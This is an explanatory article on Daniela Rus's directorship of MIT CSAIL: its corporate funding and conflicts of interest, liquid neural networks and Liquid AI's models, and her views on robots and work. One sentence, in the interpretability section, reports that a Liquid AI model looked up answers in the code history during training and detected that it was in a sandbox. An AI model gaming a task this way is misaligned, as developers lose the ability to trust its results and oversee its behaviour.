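# Daniela Rus as director of MIT CSAIL, and her views on AI

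## Rus, CSAIL and the laboratory's ties with companies since 2012

Daniela Rus is a Romanian-American roboticist who has directed the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since May 2012. In books, talks and interviews, she argues that small, adaptable models are a better approach for much of AI, that machines will help workers more than replace them, and that people can manage AI's risks. She has co-founded companies in the fields she writes about, and companies fund part of CSAIL's research.

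CSAIL is the largest laboratory on MIT's campus. MIT formed it in July 2003 by merging its Laboratory for Computer Science with its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Both descended from Project MAC, a computing programme that began in 1963 with money from the US Defense Department's research agency. The merged laboratory started with a little over 600 people. MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Key Takeaways* (2025), a summary of the annual meeting for member companies, lists over 1,700 people in more than 60 research groups, with over 900 active projects. Its research spans many fields, including robotics, cryptography, databases, computational biology and the theory of computation.

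### Rus's career and what a director controls

Rus comes from Cluj-Napoca in Romania and earned her first degree at the University of Iowa. Her doctorate at Cornell dealt with how a robot plans small, precise hand movements. She then taught at Dartmouth College, where she founded two laboratories in robotics and mobile computing, and moved to MIT in 2003. Much of her research concerns robots that coordinate with one another and "programmable matter", material whose small units can rearrange themselves. She was associate director of CSAIL from 2008 to 2011 and was appointed director in 2012, succeeding Anant Agarwal, who left to run edX, the online-course venture of MIT and Harvard. When MIT News announced her appointment, it mentioned robots from her group that could tend a garden, bake cookies and fly in swarms. According to MIT CSAIL's *Daniela Rus*, a page for Project MAC's fiftieth anniversary,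 she is the first woman to head CSAIL or either of the laboratories that formed it.

The director has limited control over research at CSAIL. A principal investigator, usually a professor, leads each group and chooses its problems. These investigators hold their appointments in MIT's academic departments, and a company that wants to pay for a single project agrees the work and the price with the researcher. The director has more say over what the groups share, such as the building, the administration and the large programmes that span the laboratory. Some of that authority has passed to others in the laboratory. *Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory*, CSAIL's report to MIT's president for 2019–20, describes nine new "Communities of Research", which govern themselves and receive $30,000 a year. The following year's report, which has the same title, lists a "CSAIL Constitution"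 meant to codify how the laboratory makes decisions.

CSAIL moved into MIT's new Schwarzman College of Computing in 2019–20 and began reporting to the college's deputy dean of research. MIT's vice president for research also oversees the laboratory. According to her biography in MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL Impact Report*, Rus was also the deputy dean of research, so for a time she held both the directorship and the post it reported to. INSEAD's *Daniela Rus*, a more recent profile, refers to the deputy deanship in the past tense.

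Rus co-founded three companies and sits on their boards, according to SNF Nostos' *Daniela Rus*, a conference biography from 2026: Liquid AI, which builds small AI models; Themis AI, which works on measuring how uncertain a model is; and Venti Technologies, which automates vehicles in ports and industrial yards. She also co-founded The Routing Company, a shared-transit business. She is a director of the warehouse-robot maker Symbotic, the software company SymphonyAI and MassRobotics, and a trustee of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. She formerly sat on the board of the research firm Gartner. She has served on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, and as a US expert for the Global Partnership on AI. In 2020 she joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an appointment covered in The Robot Report's *MIT’s Daniela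 Rus named to White House science council* (2020).

Rus also leads a project at the Air Force–MIT AI Accelerator on "guardian autonomy", which aims to support human decisions. The accelerator began in 2019 with $15 million a year and brings together MIT, its Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force.

### How a company joins

Companies and other organisations deal with the laboratory through an office called CSAIL Alliances. Its *General Information*, a February 2024 packet for prospective members, sets out the terms. A company first picks a path and signs a standard agreement, which MIT reviews. Alliances then assigns it a coordinator, who gives its staff access to the members' website and arranges an introduction to the laboratory. The company names a main contact, and others for recruiting, technology, innovation and billing. The next steps depend on how much the company pays.

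| Path | Fee per year (2024) | First commitment | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student engagement | $25,000 | 2 years | Recruiting events and student profiles |
| Affiliate | $35,000 | 2 years | Broad contact with researchers, students and start-ups |
| Partner | $90,000 | 2 years | Affiliate benefits, plus one initiative's meetings and papers, with no vote |
| Research initiative | $200,000–250,000; $450,000 for all three then running | 3 years | Affiliate benefits, plus a board seat and a vote on projects |
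| Sponsored research | By agreement | Usually at least 3 years | A research project, or a programme across several groups |

Companies get a say in what CSAIL studies by paying to join a research initiative, which is a consortium on one theme. Each member company has a seat on the initiative's executive board, alongside the CSAIL director, the professors who lead the initiative and its executive director. The board discusses problems that have no commercial solution yet and writes them up as "problem statements", which go to the whole laboratory. Researchers respond with proposals, which the board reviews before voting on which to fund, typically 5 to 10 a year. Initiatives last three to five years so that the themes change. Members may attend the meetings of other initiatives but can vote only in those they have paid to join.

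Sponsored research is a more direct agreement between one funder and one or more groups. A single project involves one researcher's group, a lab-wide project usually involves three to five groups, and a "strategic" engagement involves more than ten over five to seven years. Alliances describes all of this as research and rules out using the laboratory for contract engineering. A company can also place an employee in a research group for $95,000 a year.

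A company that sponsors research at MIT does not own inventions that MIT's people make on their own. MIT and the sponsor can also make inventions jointly. For MIT's own inventions, the sponsor can choose among three licences. An exclusive commercial licence carries royalties and lets the sponsor sublicense the invention. A non-exclusive commercial licence is royalty-free but does not allow sublicensing. The third covers only the sponsor's own continued research. MIT cannot set royalties in the research agreement, because US tax rules require it to price a patent licence at market value once the patent exists.

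The terms for software are different. If the agreement lists a program as a deliverable, the sponsor can choose a free, non-exclusive licence to use it, change it and distribute it to customers. These licences don't cover student theses or journal papers. Stephen Buckley, technical director of the SystemsThatLearn consortium, promised more open terms for many of its tools, which would come out under MIT's open-source licence.

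### The initiatives in order

Rus inherited a laboratory that already worked closely with companies. In 2012 its corporate sponsors included Boeing, Microsoft, Nokia, Pfizer, Shell and Toyota. A week after she took office, MIT News reported that Intel had chosen MIT over 54 other institutions to host a research centre on big data. The centre would anchor a new initiative called bigdata@CSAIL. Preparation for the centre and the initiative must have begun under her predecessor. The laboratory also made a seven-year, $35 million agreement with the Qatar Computing Research Institute that year.

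The Chinese insurer Ping An signed a three-year agreement with CSAIL in 2014 on customer data and speech recognition, and Rus led one of its three projects. In September 2015 Toyota set up a research centre with CSAIL to work on safer and more autonomous cars. Rus directed the centre for a time. By 2019–20 it was funding 20 projects, on subjects from drivers' gaze to robots' sense of touch, and she was an investigator on three of them.

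SystemsThatLearn began in spring 2017 as a successor to the big-data initiative and aimed to make machine-learning software easier to build and maintain. The founding companies included BT, Microsoft, Nokia Bell Labs, Salesforce and Schlumberger, and nearly 40 senior researchers took part. At the launch, covered in Robohub's *CSAIL launches artificial intelligence initiative with industry* (2017), Rus said she wanted machine learning to become "a normal part of what an operating system does". One early project, Data Civilizer, helped organisations find related data scattered across thousands of databases and files. The consortium paid for 10 projects in the 2019 fiscal year and 12 in the next.

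FinTech@CSAIL opened in July 2018 with Nasdaq, Citigroup, Ant Financial and the cryptocurrency company Ripple Labs among its founders. It funded 10 proposals in its first full year and 6 in its second. Machine Learning Applications started in 2019–20, and Future of Data, which deals with how companies collect and hold personal data, started around the same time. By February 2024 those two were running alongside an initiative on software efficiency, and SystemsThatLearn and FinTech@CSAIL were no longer listed. CSAIL's current work with finance companies is called FinTechAI.

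### Did the ties grow under Rus?

Alliances states that industry funding grew over the ten years to 2024 but gives no yearly figures. Other sources provide only partial evidence for this claim.

In its 2016–17 report to MIT's president, MIT CSAIL counted over 60 companies in its membership programme. Three years later it counted over 85, an increase of about 40 percent, and had added the student-engagement level to the existing two. These counts span only three years of Rus's directorship, which is now in its fifteenth year. They do not show how many members the programme had when she became director or how many it has today, and there is no 2012 price list to compare with the 2024 fees.

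CSAIL's research volume, roughly its yearly research spending, was $84.5 million in the 2020 fiscal year, 88 percent more than ten years earlier. That implies spending of about $45 million in 2010, two years before Rus became director. CSAIL also reported growth of 33.5 percent over the last five of those years, which implies about $63 million in 2015. Spending therefore rose by about 40 percent in the first half of the decade and by a third in the second. In 2021 it was nearly unchanged at $84.1 million, although that total excludes the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body that the 2020 figure includes.

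These totals are hard to use mainly because they mix company money with government money. The laboratory's sponsors include the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, and an increase in the total could come entirely from them. MIT News reported 900 members and about 50 groups in 2012, and more than 1,700 people and 60 groups in 2025. It seems safe to conclude that CSAIL grew a great deal under Rus and that its company membership grew during at least part of that time. It is harder to establish how much of this was her doing, since companies everywhere were looking for machine-learning expertise in those years.

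### The case for company money and the objections

Rus argues that both sides gain from these ties. Universities advance the science and train people companies will hire, and companies see new ideas early enough to think through what they mean. Alliances adds that researchers learn about real problems they would not otherwise encounter. Rus also says that every dollar a company puts into a partnership is "leveraged 40 times". She attributes this figure to the National Science Foundation's Industry–University Cooperative Research Centers programme, which supports university centres where companies pool their fees.

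Rus quotes the figure without a year or a method, and it describes a federal programme's centres, whose membership and finances may differ from those of CSAIL's consortia. In a pooled fund, leverage normally means the amount of research a member can draw on for each dollar it pays. SystemsThatLearn had gained 11 members by 2019, so if all of them paid the same fee, each had access to about 11 dollars of research per dollar. A ratio of 40 would require 40 members paying equal fees, or a count that includes research other funders paid for. Either way, the ratio measures the cost of the research, which may be far from its value to the company. In its pitch to members, MIT CSAIL Alliances cites a more modest statistic from a 2019 survey of 320 large firms by Neil Thompson, Didier Bonnet and Yun Ye. Two-thirds drew innovations from universities, but only 9 percent said their most successful recent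 projects came from a university.

The usual objection to such arrangements is that sponsors bend research towards their own needs. Influence over the agenda is part of what companies pay for when they join a CSAIL initiative, and Alliances advertises "a seat at the table". The companies write the problem statements and vote on the proposals, so a researcher whose interests match no problem statement gets nothing from that fund. Their influence is limited because professors write the proposals, nobody has to apply, and the sums are modest. SystemsThatLearn and FinTech@CSAIL had attracted 25 members between them by 2020. At the 2024 fees, 25 members would pay $5 million to $6.25 million a year, or 6 to 7 percent of CSAIL's research volume in 2020.

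Large agreements with single funders probably matter more. Qatar's averaged $5 million a year, and the Taiwanese computer maker Quanta agreed to $12.5 million over five years for work on health care. In 2019–20 CSAIL had ten lab-wide collaborations like these, including those with governments, and 72 of its roughly 115 principal investigators took part in at least one. A professor there can easily avoid any particular sponsor but would find it harder to avoid all of them.

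The agreement with iFlytek raised a different objection, about who the sponsor is. CSAIL began a five-year collaboration with iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, in 2018. In October 2019 the US government sanctioned the company over allegations that its technology was used for surveillance and human rights abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. MIT announced that it would review its links with the sanctioned firms, and by April 2020 it had ended the agreement. CSAIL still listed iFlytek as a sponsor in its report for 2019–20 and dropped it the following year. Ping An, the retailer JD.com and Suzhou Industrial Park stayed on the list, so MIT had not turned away from Chinese funding in general. The sanctions came after the signing, which is a partial defence, but it took the government's action to prompt MIT's review.

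### A director who founds companies

Rus's own businesses raise the separate question of conflicts of interest. MIT, like other American research universities, allows professors to start companies, own shares in them and advise them. It asks them to disclose those interests and expects outside work to take no more than about a day a week. When public health agencies fund the research, federal rules also require investigators to report related financial interests. The university must then judge whether an interest could bias the work and, if so, manage the conflict. It might require the researcher to tell co-authors and readers, or have someone independent check the results.

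Such rules work well for Rus as an investigator. If her group takes a grant to study the kind of network that Liquid AI commercialises, her stake in the company is clearly something to disclose. The rules are harder to apply to her powers as director, which extend to projects in which she is not an investigator. She sits on the board of every initiative, and competitors and customers of her companies may also sit there. Alliances introduces member companies to young start-ups built on CSAIL technology, which is useful to any founder, and Liquid AI came out of CSAIL in 2023. The usual remedy is recusal, in which someone else decides in the director's place. Most of CSAIL's staff report to the director, however, and recusal works best when the person deciding does not.

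Rus's own companies give her a financial interest in some of the technical claims she makes in public, above all that small models can do much of the work of large ones. None of this is evidence that she has steered money or customers towards those companies.

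## The case for small, adaptable models: liquid neural networks and Liquid AI

Rus thinks the AI field judges progress too much by size. She believes models should also be judged on how little computing power they need, how well they handle conditions absent from their training, and whether engineers can find out why they made a decision. When her group published a faster kind of liquid neural network in 2022, she described it in MIT EECS's *Solving brain dynamics gives rise to flexible machine-learning models* as "causal, compact, explainable, and efficient to train and predict."

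Her argument is strongest for robots. In a 2024 TED talk she pointed out that a robot's AI has to run on a computer that fits on its body, which rules out a server farm. A robot could send its camera images to a remote model instead, but it would need a reliable connection and have to wait for each reply. During a half-second wait, a car at motorway speed travels about 15 metres.

Rus and Mone write in *An Excerpt from The Mind's Mirror* (2024) that the idea for a smaller model came from a Sunday-morning run at a conference. Rus was jogging with Radu Grosu, a computer scientist at TU Wien, and complained that the models everyone was using for self-driving cars were enormous, that their performance wasn't guaranteed, and that nobody could explain their bad decisions. They then discussed *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a millimetre-long worm that finds food and reproduces with 302 neurons, compared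 with about 86 billion in a human brain. Their students soon started building a model together.

### A neuron that changes speed

A neuron in a liquid network has a state that changes continuously over time. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, a paper Rus and Grosu co-wrote, defined it by this equation:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f] x + f A

Here x is the neuron's state and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. The number τ (tau) is the neuron's basic time constant, in seconds. A is the value that input pulls the state towards, and f is the output of a small neural network that takes the current input and the states of connected neurons. In the example below, f lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts τ, A and the weights of the network that computes f.

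Older continuous-time networks used a simpler equation, dx/dt = −x/τ + f. In those networks the input pushes the state up or down, but the state always responds at the speed that τ sets. In the liquid version f also multiplies x, so the input changes the speed as well. To see by how much, hold f constant for a moment and rearrange the equation:

dx/dt = −(x − x\*) / τ_eff, where τ_eff = 1/(1/τ + f) = τ/(1 + τf) and x\* = τ_eff · f · A

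The state moves towards a resting value, x\*, and closes about 63 percent of the remaining gap in each effective time constant, τ_eff.

In a neuron with τ = 10 seconds and A = 1, a weak input that gives f = 0.1 produces an effective time constant of 10/(1 + 1) = 5 seconds and a resting value of 0.5. A strong input that gives f = 0.9 shortens the time constant to 10/(1 + 9) = 1 second and raises the resting value to 0.9. If the state starts at zero, it reaches about 0.09 after one second of the weak input and about 0.57 after one second of the strong one. The neuron therefore reacts quickly to strong signals and smooths out weak ones.

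Hasani and colleagues also proved that the time constant and the state stay within fixed limits, so even a very large input cannot make the output grow without limit. They describe the equation as loosely related to one that neuroscientists use for neurons in small animals, in which charge leaks out of a cell while signals from other cells push its voltage towards a set level.

### Getting rid of the solver

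The equation is slow to compute. Because f depends on the state and on a changing input, no simple formula gives the state at a later time. A program called a solver has to advance the state in small steps and recalculate f at each one. In the strong-input example, the 2020 team's solver takes ten steps of a tenth of a second to simulate one neuron for one second, and gives 0.55, close to the true 0.57. Standard solvers do worse because some parts of the system change much faster than others, which forces them to take very small steps.

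Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022) found a way round this in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*. The exact solution contains an integral over the whole history of the input, which has no general formula. The team worked out the integral for an input that stays constant over short stretches, then used the result to approximate the general case. Elapsed time appears directly in their formula, so a program can calculate the network's state at any moment in one step. They tested the formula by substituting it for the equation in a trained driving network, and the output matched the original with a mean squared error of 0.006.

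The network they went on to train, called CfC, is a further step away from the equation. The formula contains an exponential term that fades so fast that training stalls, so they replaced it with a gentler curve:

x(t) = σ(−f t) · g + [1 − σ(−f t)] · h

In this formula, g and h are two more small networks, and σ is a function that turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. As time passes, the weight shifts from g to h, and f controls how quickly. *MTLiquid* (2026), a paper on lightweight health monitors, points out that time is another input to the gate. Readings that arrive at irregular intervals therefore need no special treatment.

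The speed gains are large, but they depend on the comparison. MIT announced that the new models were 220 times faster on records from 8,000 intensive-care patients, but that figure is for training and compares them with a continuous-time model that needs a solver. Hasani and colleagues found that CfCs were about three times faster on average than modern gated recurrent networks, which don't need a solver, and that their accuracy was competitive. On a simulated walking robot, a CfC variant also had a lower error than a transformer, the design behind most large language models (0.617 against 0.761).

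### The car and the drone

The best-known demonstration predates the faster version. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) trained a network to keep a car in its lane by imitating human drivers. A convolutional network first extracts 32 visual features from each camera image. These feed 19 liquid neurons, which determine how far to steer. The neurons are joined by 253 connections in a sparse pattern modelled on the worm's wiring.

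The whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters, according to TU Wien Informatics. Most of them must be in the image layers, since the recurrent part of the 2022 version needed only about 4,000 for the same task. If the 2020 control network was no bigger than that, the image layers held around 95 percent of the parameters. Some accounts omit these layers, including *Daniela Rus receives Bavarian Minister-President's High-Tech Prize* (Gordon and Shipps, 2026), which mentions the 19 control neurons.

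The team compared its network with a conventional convolutional network, an LSTM (a widely used recurrent network with a gated memory) and an older continuous-time network. Synced (2020) reported that the errors were comparable, but the full liquid system was 63 times smaller than the convolutional one. In later tests with noise added to the camera images, the liquid networks kept focusing on the same parts of the road, while the noise disrupted the convolutional network and the LSTM. The experiment did not show how far engineers could shrink an ordinary network. Lane-keeping is also a narrow task that leaves out junctions, pedestrians and choosing a route.

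In a 2023 paper in *Science Robotics*, Makram Chahine, Hasani, Rus and others tested whether liquid networks could guide a drone in unfamiliar places. A human pilot flew a quadcopter towards a target in a wood in summer, and several kinds of network learned to imitate the flights from camera images. The team then tested the networks in other seasons and in built-up surroundings, and with the target farther away or partly hidden. The liquid networks reached the target more reliably than the alternatives, which included LSTMs. The researchers attributed this to the liquid networks having learned to follow the target and ignore the scenery.

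That is good evidence for adaptability, but only within a small class of models. The competitors were all compact networks trained on the same few flights. The team did not test a large vision model already trained on images of woods in every season, which is the comparison that advocates of scale would have chosen.

*Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*, a study by outside researchers (Thu, Oo and Supnithi, 2026), compared CfC with LSTM on event-camera recordings, pen-stroke drawings, handwriting and the detection of sepsis in hospital patients. The researchers changed only the core of the network, then deleted some of the time steps to imitate failing sensors. CfC used its parameters more efficiently and handled missing data better, mainly where the data arrive as a stream over time. This supports the claim for sensors and medical records.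 However, LSTM dates from 1997, and the study did not test transformers, which the best handwriting systems now use.

*Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, a survey by Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), disputes one of the original theoretical claims. Hasani and colleagues had measured how long and winding a path a network's state traces as an input runs through it, and reported that liquid networks had "superior expressivity" compared with other continuous-time networks, meaning that they could represent more complex behaviour. The survey ranks liquid networks above older networks with fixed time constants but below general neural differential equations, in which a network can set the rate of change in any way. This ranking seems logically right, since a liquid neuron is a special case of the general equation, restricted in a way that gives it stability.

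### Liquid AI and what is left of the worm

Hasani, Lechner, Alexander Amini and Rus founded Liquid AI in 2023 to commercialise this research. The company has raised over $250 million, according to Pillay's profile of Rus in *TIME* (2026). In November 2025 it announced a multiyear partnership with Shopify, which will use Liquid AI's models for search on its shopping platform. In April 2026 it agreed to put its models into some Mercedes-Benz cars.

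Hasani is the company's chief executive, and Rus sits on its board. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists her among 33 contributors in alphabetical order, so her part in the models' design is hard to judge.

Those products are language models called liquid foundation models, or LFMs, and they contain very little of the 2020 neuron. Liquid AI chose the design of its second generation, LFM2, by automated search. The search assembled candidate models from many kinds of building block, including CfC, and measured their speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop chip. It discarded any that were too slow or too large and ranked the rest on speed, memory use, and quality, which was measured with more than 50 tests. The search repeatedly produced the same mixture of two blocks, neither of which is a liquid neuron.

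Most layers in that mixture are gated short convolutions. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short convolution blends each token with its immediate neighbours, which in LFM2 are the two tokens before it. The gates are numbers that the model calculates from the text and uses to strengthen or weaken parts of the signal before and after the blending. These layers need little computation and memory because they store only the last few tokens.

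The remaining layers use grouped-query attention. Attention lets each token draw on every earlier token, which a model needs in order to find a name from ten pages back. The model stores "keys" and "values" for the whole text, and these take up more memory as the text grows. Normally, each of several attention units, called heads, keeps its own set of keys and values. Grouped-query attention has heads share sets instead. In the 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2 model, 32 heads share 8 sets, which cuts the storage to a quarter. Six of its 16 layers use attention and the other ten are convolutions.

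Liquid AI found that adding more elaborate blocks to this mixture did not improve quality and usually made the models slower. On a Samsung Galaxy S25, the 1.2-billion-parameter model processed a short prompt at 335 tokens a second, faster than Meta's Llama-3.2-1B at 229 but slower than Google's Gemma-3-1B at 377.

The company describes liquid networks as an inspiration for LFM2, and Razzaq and colleagues call the family "liquid-inspired". In both designs, the input controls how the model processes information. This is a real connection, but LSTMs have had input-controlled gates since 1997, and according to the survey, researchers can read those gates as adjustable time constants too. LFM2 has no differential equation and no wiring taken from the worm, and it uses attention, the central operation of the transformer. In the 2022 paper, Rus and her co-authors more or less predicted this outcome.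 They called transformers "great choices" for language, where data and computing power are plentiful, and recommended CfCs for irregular data and small devices. We can therefore learn little about LFMs from the car and drone results, or about liquid neurons from good LFM scores.

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), published on 13 October, introduced a larger model with the same two building blocks. It has 24 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion for each token, because most of its layers contain 64 alternative sub-networks, or "experts", and send each token to four of them. The company compared it with models that have somewhat more parameters. These are its own figures, and higher is better:

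| Test | LFM2.5-24B | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B | Nemotron-3.5 (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (work in business software) | 27.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| LiveClaw (tasks for AI agents) | 48.1 | 38.2 | 41.3 | 37.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 74.7 | 64.2 | 47.4 | 71.7 |
| WebArena Verified (using websites) | 26.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 74.4 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 72.4 |
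| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 51.0 | 66.2 | 25.8 | 53.4 |

The model does best at following instructions and using tools, but trails Alibaba's Qwen on coding and knowledge. Liquid AI recommends pairing it with a search tool when a job needs a lot of facts.

Two weeks later the company moved further from the original idea. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes a new text model with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers. Nearly half of the layers now use attention. Six use full attention, and five use "sliding-window" attention, which covers only the last 256 tokens. The other thirteen are convolutions.

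### Small models against scale

Many researchers expect larger models to outperform smaller ones. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten designs built on human insight. A network modelled on a worm's nervous system is clearly such a design. From 2020 onwards, studies of scaling laws gave quantitative support to the case for larger models, finding that language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computation.

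The strongest models overall in late 2026 are large ones that run in data centres, and Liquid AI does not dispute this. Its LFM2 report concedes that small models "cannot match the breadth and depth" of frontier systems, and its LFM3 announcement says that larger models still do better on knowledge and on coding by AI agents. The company reports that LFM3-1.7B scores 63 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 80 for Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5-9B.

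Small models are cheaper, faster and more private. The LFM3 text model takes up about one gigabyte when compressed, so it fits on a phone, costs nothing per query and can keep a user's messages on the device. On AutomationBench it scored 41, against 15 for the much larger Qwen model. In *Liquid AI builds personal AI around device-level context* (Anthony, 2026), Jeffrey Li, Liquid AI's chief operating officer, argues that phones, watches and cars have access to far more of a person's life than a data centre does, but that software designed for the cloud doesn't suit them because their computing power is fixed.

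The two camps are closer than this suggests, because today's small models depend on scale during training. LFM2 was trained partly to copy the outputs of a larger model. LFM3-1.7B trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 13,000 for each parameter. Using the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly 70 percent of the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, a model a hundred times its size. Such a model needs little computation to run but a great deal to train. Rus's position holds up well as a claim about which model to put in a car or a phone, but it has little support so far as a claim about how to build the most capable AI.

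### Are fewer neurons easier to understand?

Rus's case also rests on small networks being open to inspection. Hasani said of the driving network that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified", as quoted in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020). The team also found that the network concentrated on the kerb and the horizon, as a sensible driver does. *New deep learning models*, a release from ISTA, the Austrian institute where Lechner was studying, presents interpretability and robustness as the method's two main advantages.

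A low neuron count may not be enough to make a network understandable. The 19 neurons receive features from image layers with perhaps 70,000 parameters, and if those layers misclassify a shadow as a kerb, even a perfect account of the 19 will not explain the error. Small networks with feedback can also behave in complicated ways. Razzaq and colleagues cite work by Randall Beer, who found that just two continuous-time neurons can settle down, oscillate, or have more than one stable state. Biologists published a nearly complete map of the C. elegans worm's wiring in 1986 and spent the following decades arguing over how its 302 neurons produce its behaviour.

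The neuron-by-neuron analysis does not apply to the company's language models, which have billions of parameters. During training, LFM2.5-24B-A2B looked up answers in the history of the code it was supposed to fix and surprised its developers by detecting that it was in a sandbox, a sealed test environment.

A fair test of the claim that the 19-neuron network is easier to understand would measure how well people can predict its behavior. Researchers could give analysts the network, with a written account of what each neuron does, and ask them to predict how the car will steer on unfamiliar roads, where it will fail, and what will happen when a particular neuron is switched off. One control group would see only recordings of the car's past driving, and another would study an LSTM of the same size. If the analysts with the liquid network predicted no better than the group that saw only recordings,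 then its small size would mean it needs less computation, but would not have made it easier to understand.

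## The case that machines will help workers: "The Heart and the Chip" and Rus on jobs

Rus wants small models largely so that they can run inside robots, and she wants those robots to work alongside people. She and the science writer Gregory Mone make that case in *The Heart and the Chip* (2024). The "heart" is what people bring to a job, such as judgement, creativity and concern for others, and the "chip" is the machine's speed and precision. *Robots aren’t magic, but they could give humans ‘superpowers’*, an excerpt from the book's introduction, compares robots to hammers, which are neither good nor bad in themselves.

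### What a robot is and what it could do

Rus and Mone define a robot as a body joined to a brain. The body includes sensors, motors, computers and a power supply, and the brain is the software that controls them. Under this definition, almost any object can become a robot. In *Why Robots Are an Asset–Not a Threat–to Human Happiness*, they describe a window shade that moved with the sun. Rus's group built it because daylight was making it hard for her students to see their screens. The body also sets limits that software can't remove, such as a robot on wheels being unable to climb stairs.

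Many of the book's examples are of machines that extend what one person can do. In a 2024 podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, Rus talked about her father, a keen gardener who now has trouble digging holes and lifting heavy things when he puts up fences against deer. An exoskeleton, a wearable frame with motors, could give him back some strength. Companies already sell some exoskeletons, but her group's clothes with built-in sensors and motors are still prototypes. The group also worked with the singer Andrea Bocelli, who is visually impaired, on a belt and necklace that give him more information about his surroundings than a white cane can.

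Rus's favourite medical example is a pill-sized robot. A swallowed button battery can lodge in a child's stomach tissue within an hour, and doctors then have to operate. Her group folded a robot out of sausage casing. A magnetic field steers it to the battery so that a small magnet can pull the battery free. By 2024 the group had shown that this worked in a silicone stomach but had yet to test it in pigs or people.

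### Physical AI and the trouble with hands

In her 2024 TED talk, Rus used the term "physical intelligence" for what the industry calls physical AI. *MIT’s AI Robotics Lab Director Is Building People-Centered Robots*, a 2026 profile from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, gives her definition as a machine that can understand changing surroundings, cope with surprises and make decisions in real time.

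In her view, large AI models don't provide this by themselves. They need more computing power than a drone can carry, and nothing guarantees that their instructions will stay within safe limits. They also lack the physical common sense that a person uses to keep a glass of water upright.

The harder problem is handling objects. When the podcast interviewer raised humanoid robots and the work of a waiter, Rus said that it is easier to send a robot to Mars than to get it to clear a dining table. Robots still lack hands that can apply the right range of forces, senses good enough to guide them, and software that can plan when every touch moves something. A human shape solves none of these problems, so there is good reason to doubt that humanoids will soon do general housework. In the 2026 profile, Rus still expected robots to cope unaided in different environments only "someday".

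Rus and Mone want builders to certify their machines, be able to explain how the machines behave, and think through what could go wrong, with help from science-fiction writers. They also want developers to use renewable energy and take a version of the doctors' Hippocratic oath. Publishers Weekly's 2024 review called *The Heart and the Chip* stimulating but found these last two proposals inadequate. Kirkus Reviews praised Rus's authority and left open whether her optimism was justified.

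Sam Kean was harsher in The American Scholar's *Thought Experimenter*. He enjoyed the inventions but thought Rus too casual about failure. In the book, she considers whom a self-driving car should hit if it can't avoid everyone, and answers that better sensors will let it brake in time. Kean objected that sensors and brakes can fail. He also disliked her idea of a glove that guides children's hands as they learn to write, because struggling is part of learning. His first objection seems right. Better sensors make such emergencies rarer, but the car still needs a rule for the ones that remain.

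### A forecast about road deaths

Rus has offered a date for one part of physical AI, driving. In *Remarks about AI*, a talk from September 2017, she predicted that self-driving technology would "significantly reduce road fatalities" before the end of the decade.

It didn't. According to the US road-safety regulator, about 37,500 people died on American roads in 2017, about 36,400 in 2019, about 39,000 in 2020 and over 43,000 in 2021. Self-driving cars can't explain the small fall from 2017 to 2019, because hardly any were on the road. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened its driverless taxi service to the general public only in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area.

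By 2024 Rus had become much more cautious. In the book, she tells people who ask when their car will drive them to work that it won't be for a long time. She said on the podcast that even some of the best object recognition systems are wrong about 10 percent of the time, which is far too often for a car in city traffic. The 10 percent figure probably overstates the difficulty, since a car sees the same pedestrian in many images and with several kinds of sensor. Waymo was already carrying paying passengers around San Francisco without drivers.

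Her forecast may still be right about the direction. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, the company's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. That distance is too short to show an effect on deaths, because American traffic kills roughly 1.3 people per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death over it.

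### Tasks, not jobs

In the 2017 talk, Rus also argued that people should ask which activities machines will take over, rather than which jobs will exist in twenty years. Software might do a teacher's grading, for example, and leave more time for students. A lawyer would spend less time reviewing documents and more time advising clients. The new technology would also create industries that need workers, as happened when machines replaced most farm labour.

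She accepted that the move off the farms was "messy" and "sometimes painful". To make the next change easier, she wanted coding lessons for every child, training for displaced workers and a safety net. She cited the example of a Kentucky company that had taught former coal miners to program.

Rus's two 2024 books make the same argument. In *The Heart and the Chip*, she says that computers eliminated 3.5 million jobs between 1980 and 2015 but created 19 million. *The Mind's Mirror* has a chapter called "Will AI Steal Your Job?" and repeatedly concludes that people are more necessary than ever, according to Kirkus Reviews. MIT News quotes Rus's statement in the book that new technologies "undoubtedly disrupt existing jobs" but also create whole industries. In July 2026, she told Gordon and Shipps that AI lets machines do work people don't want to do.

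Rus's view of what machines can't do changed. In 2017 she said that computers couldn't write a compelling legal brief and were incapable of creative work. By 2024 she and Mone accepted that a program's text might be indistinguishable from a person's, and claimed only that there would be no AI Shakespeare or Tolstoy. That limit protects office workers much less, because few of their jobs require writing of that quality. The advice to teach everyone to code is also a less reliable way to protect jobs now that programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI.

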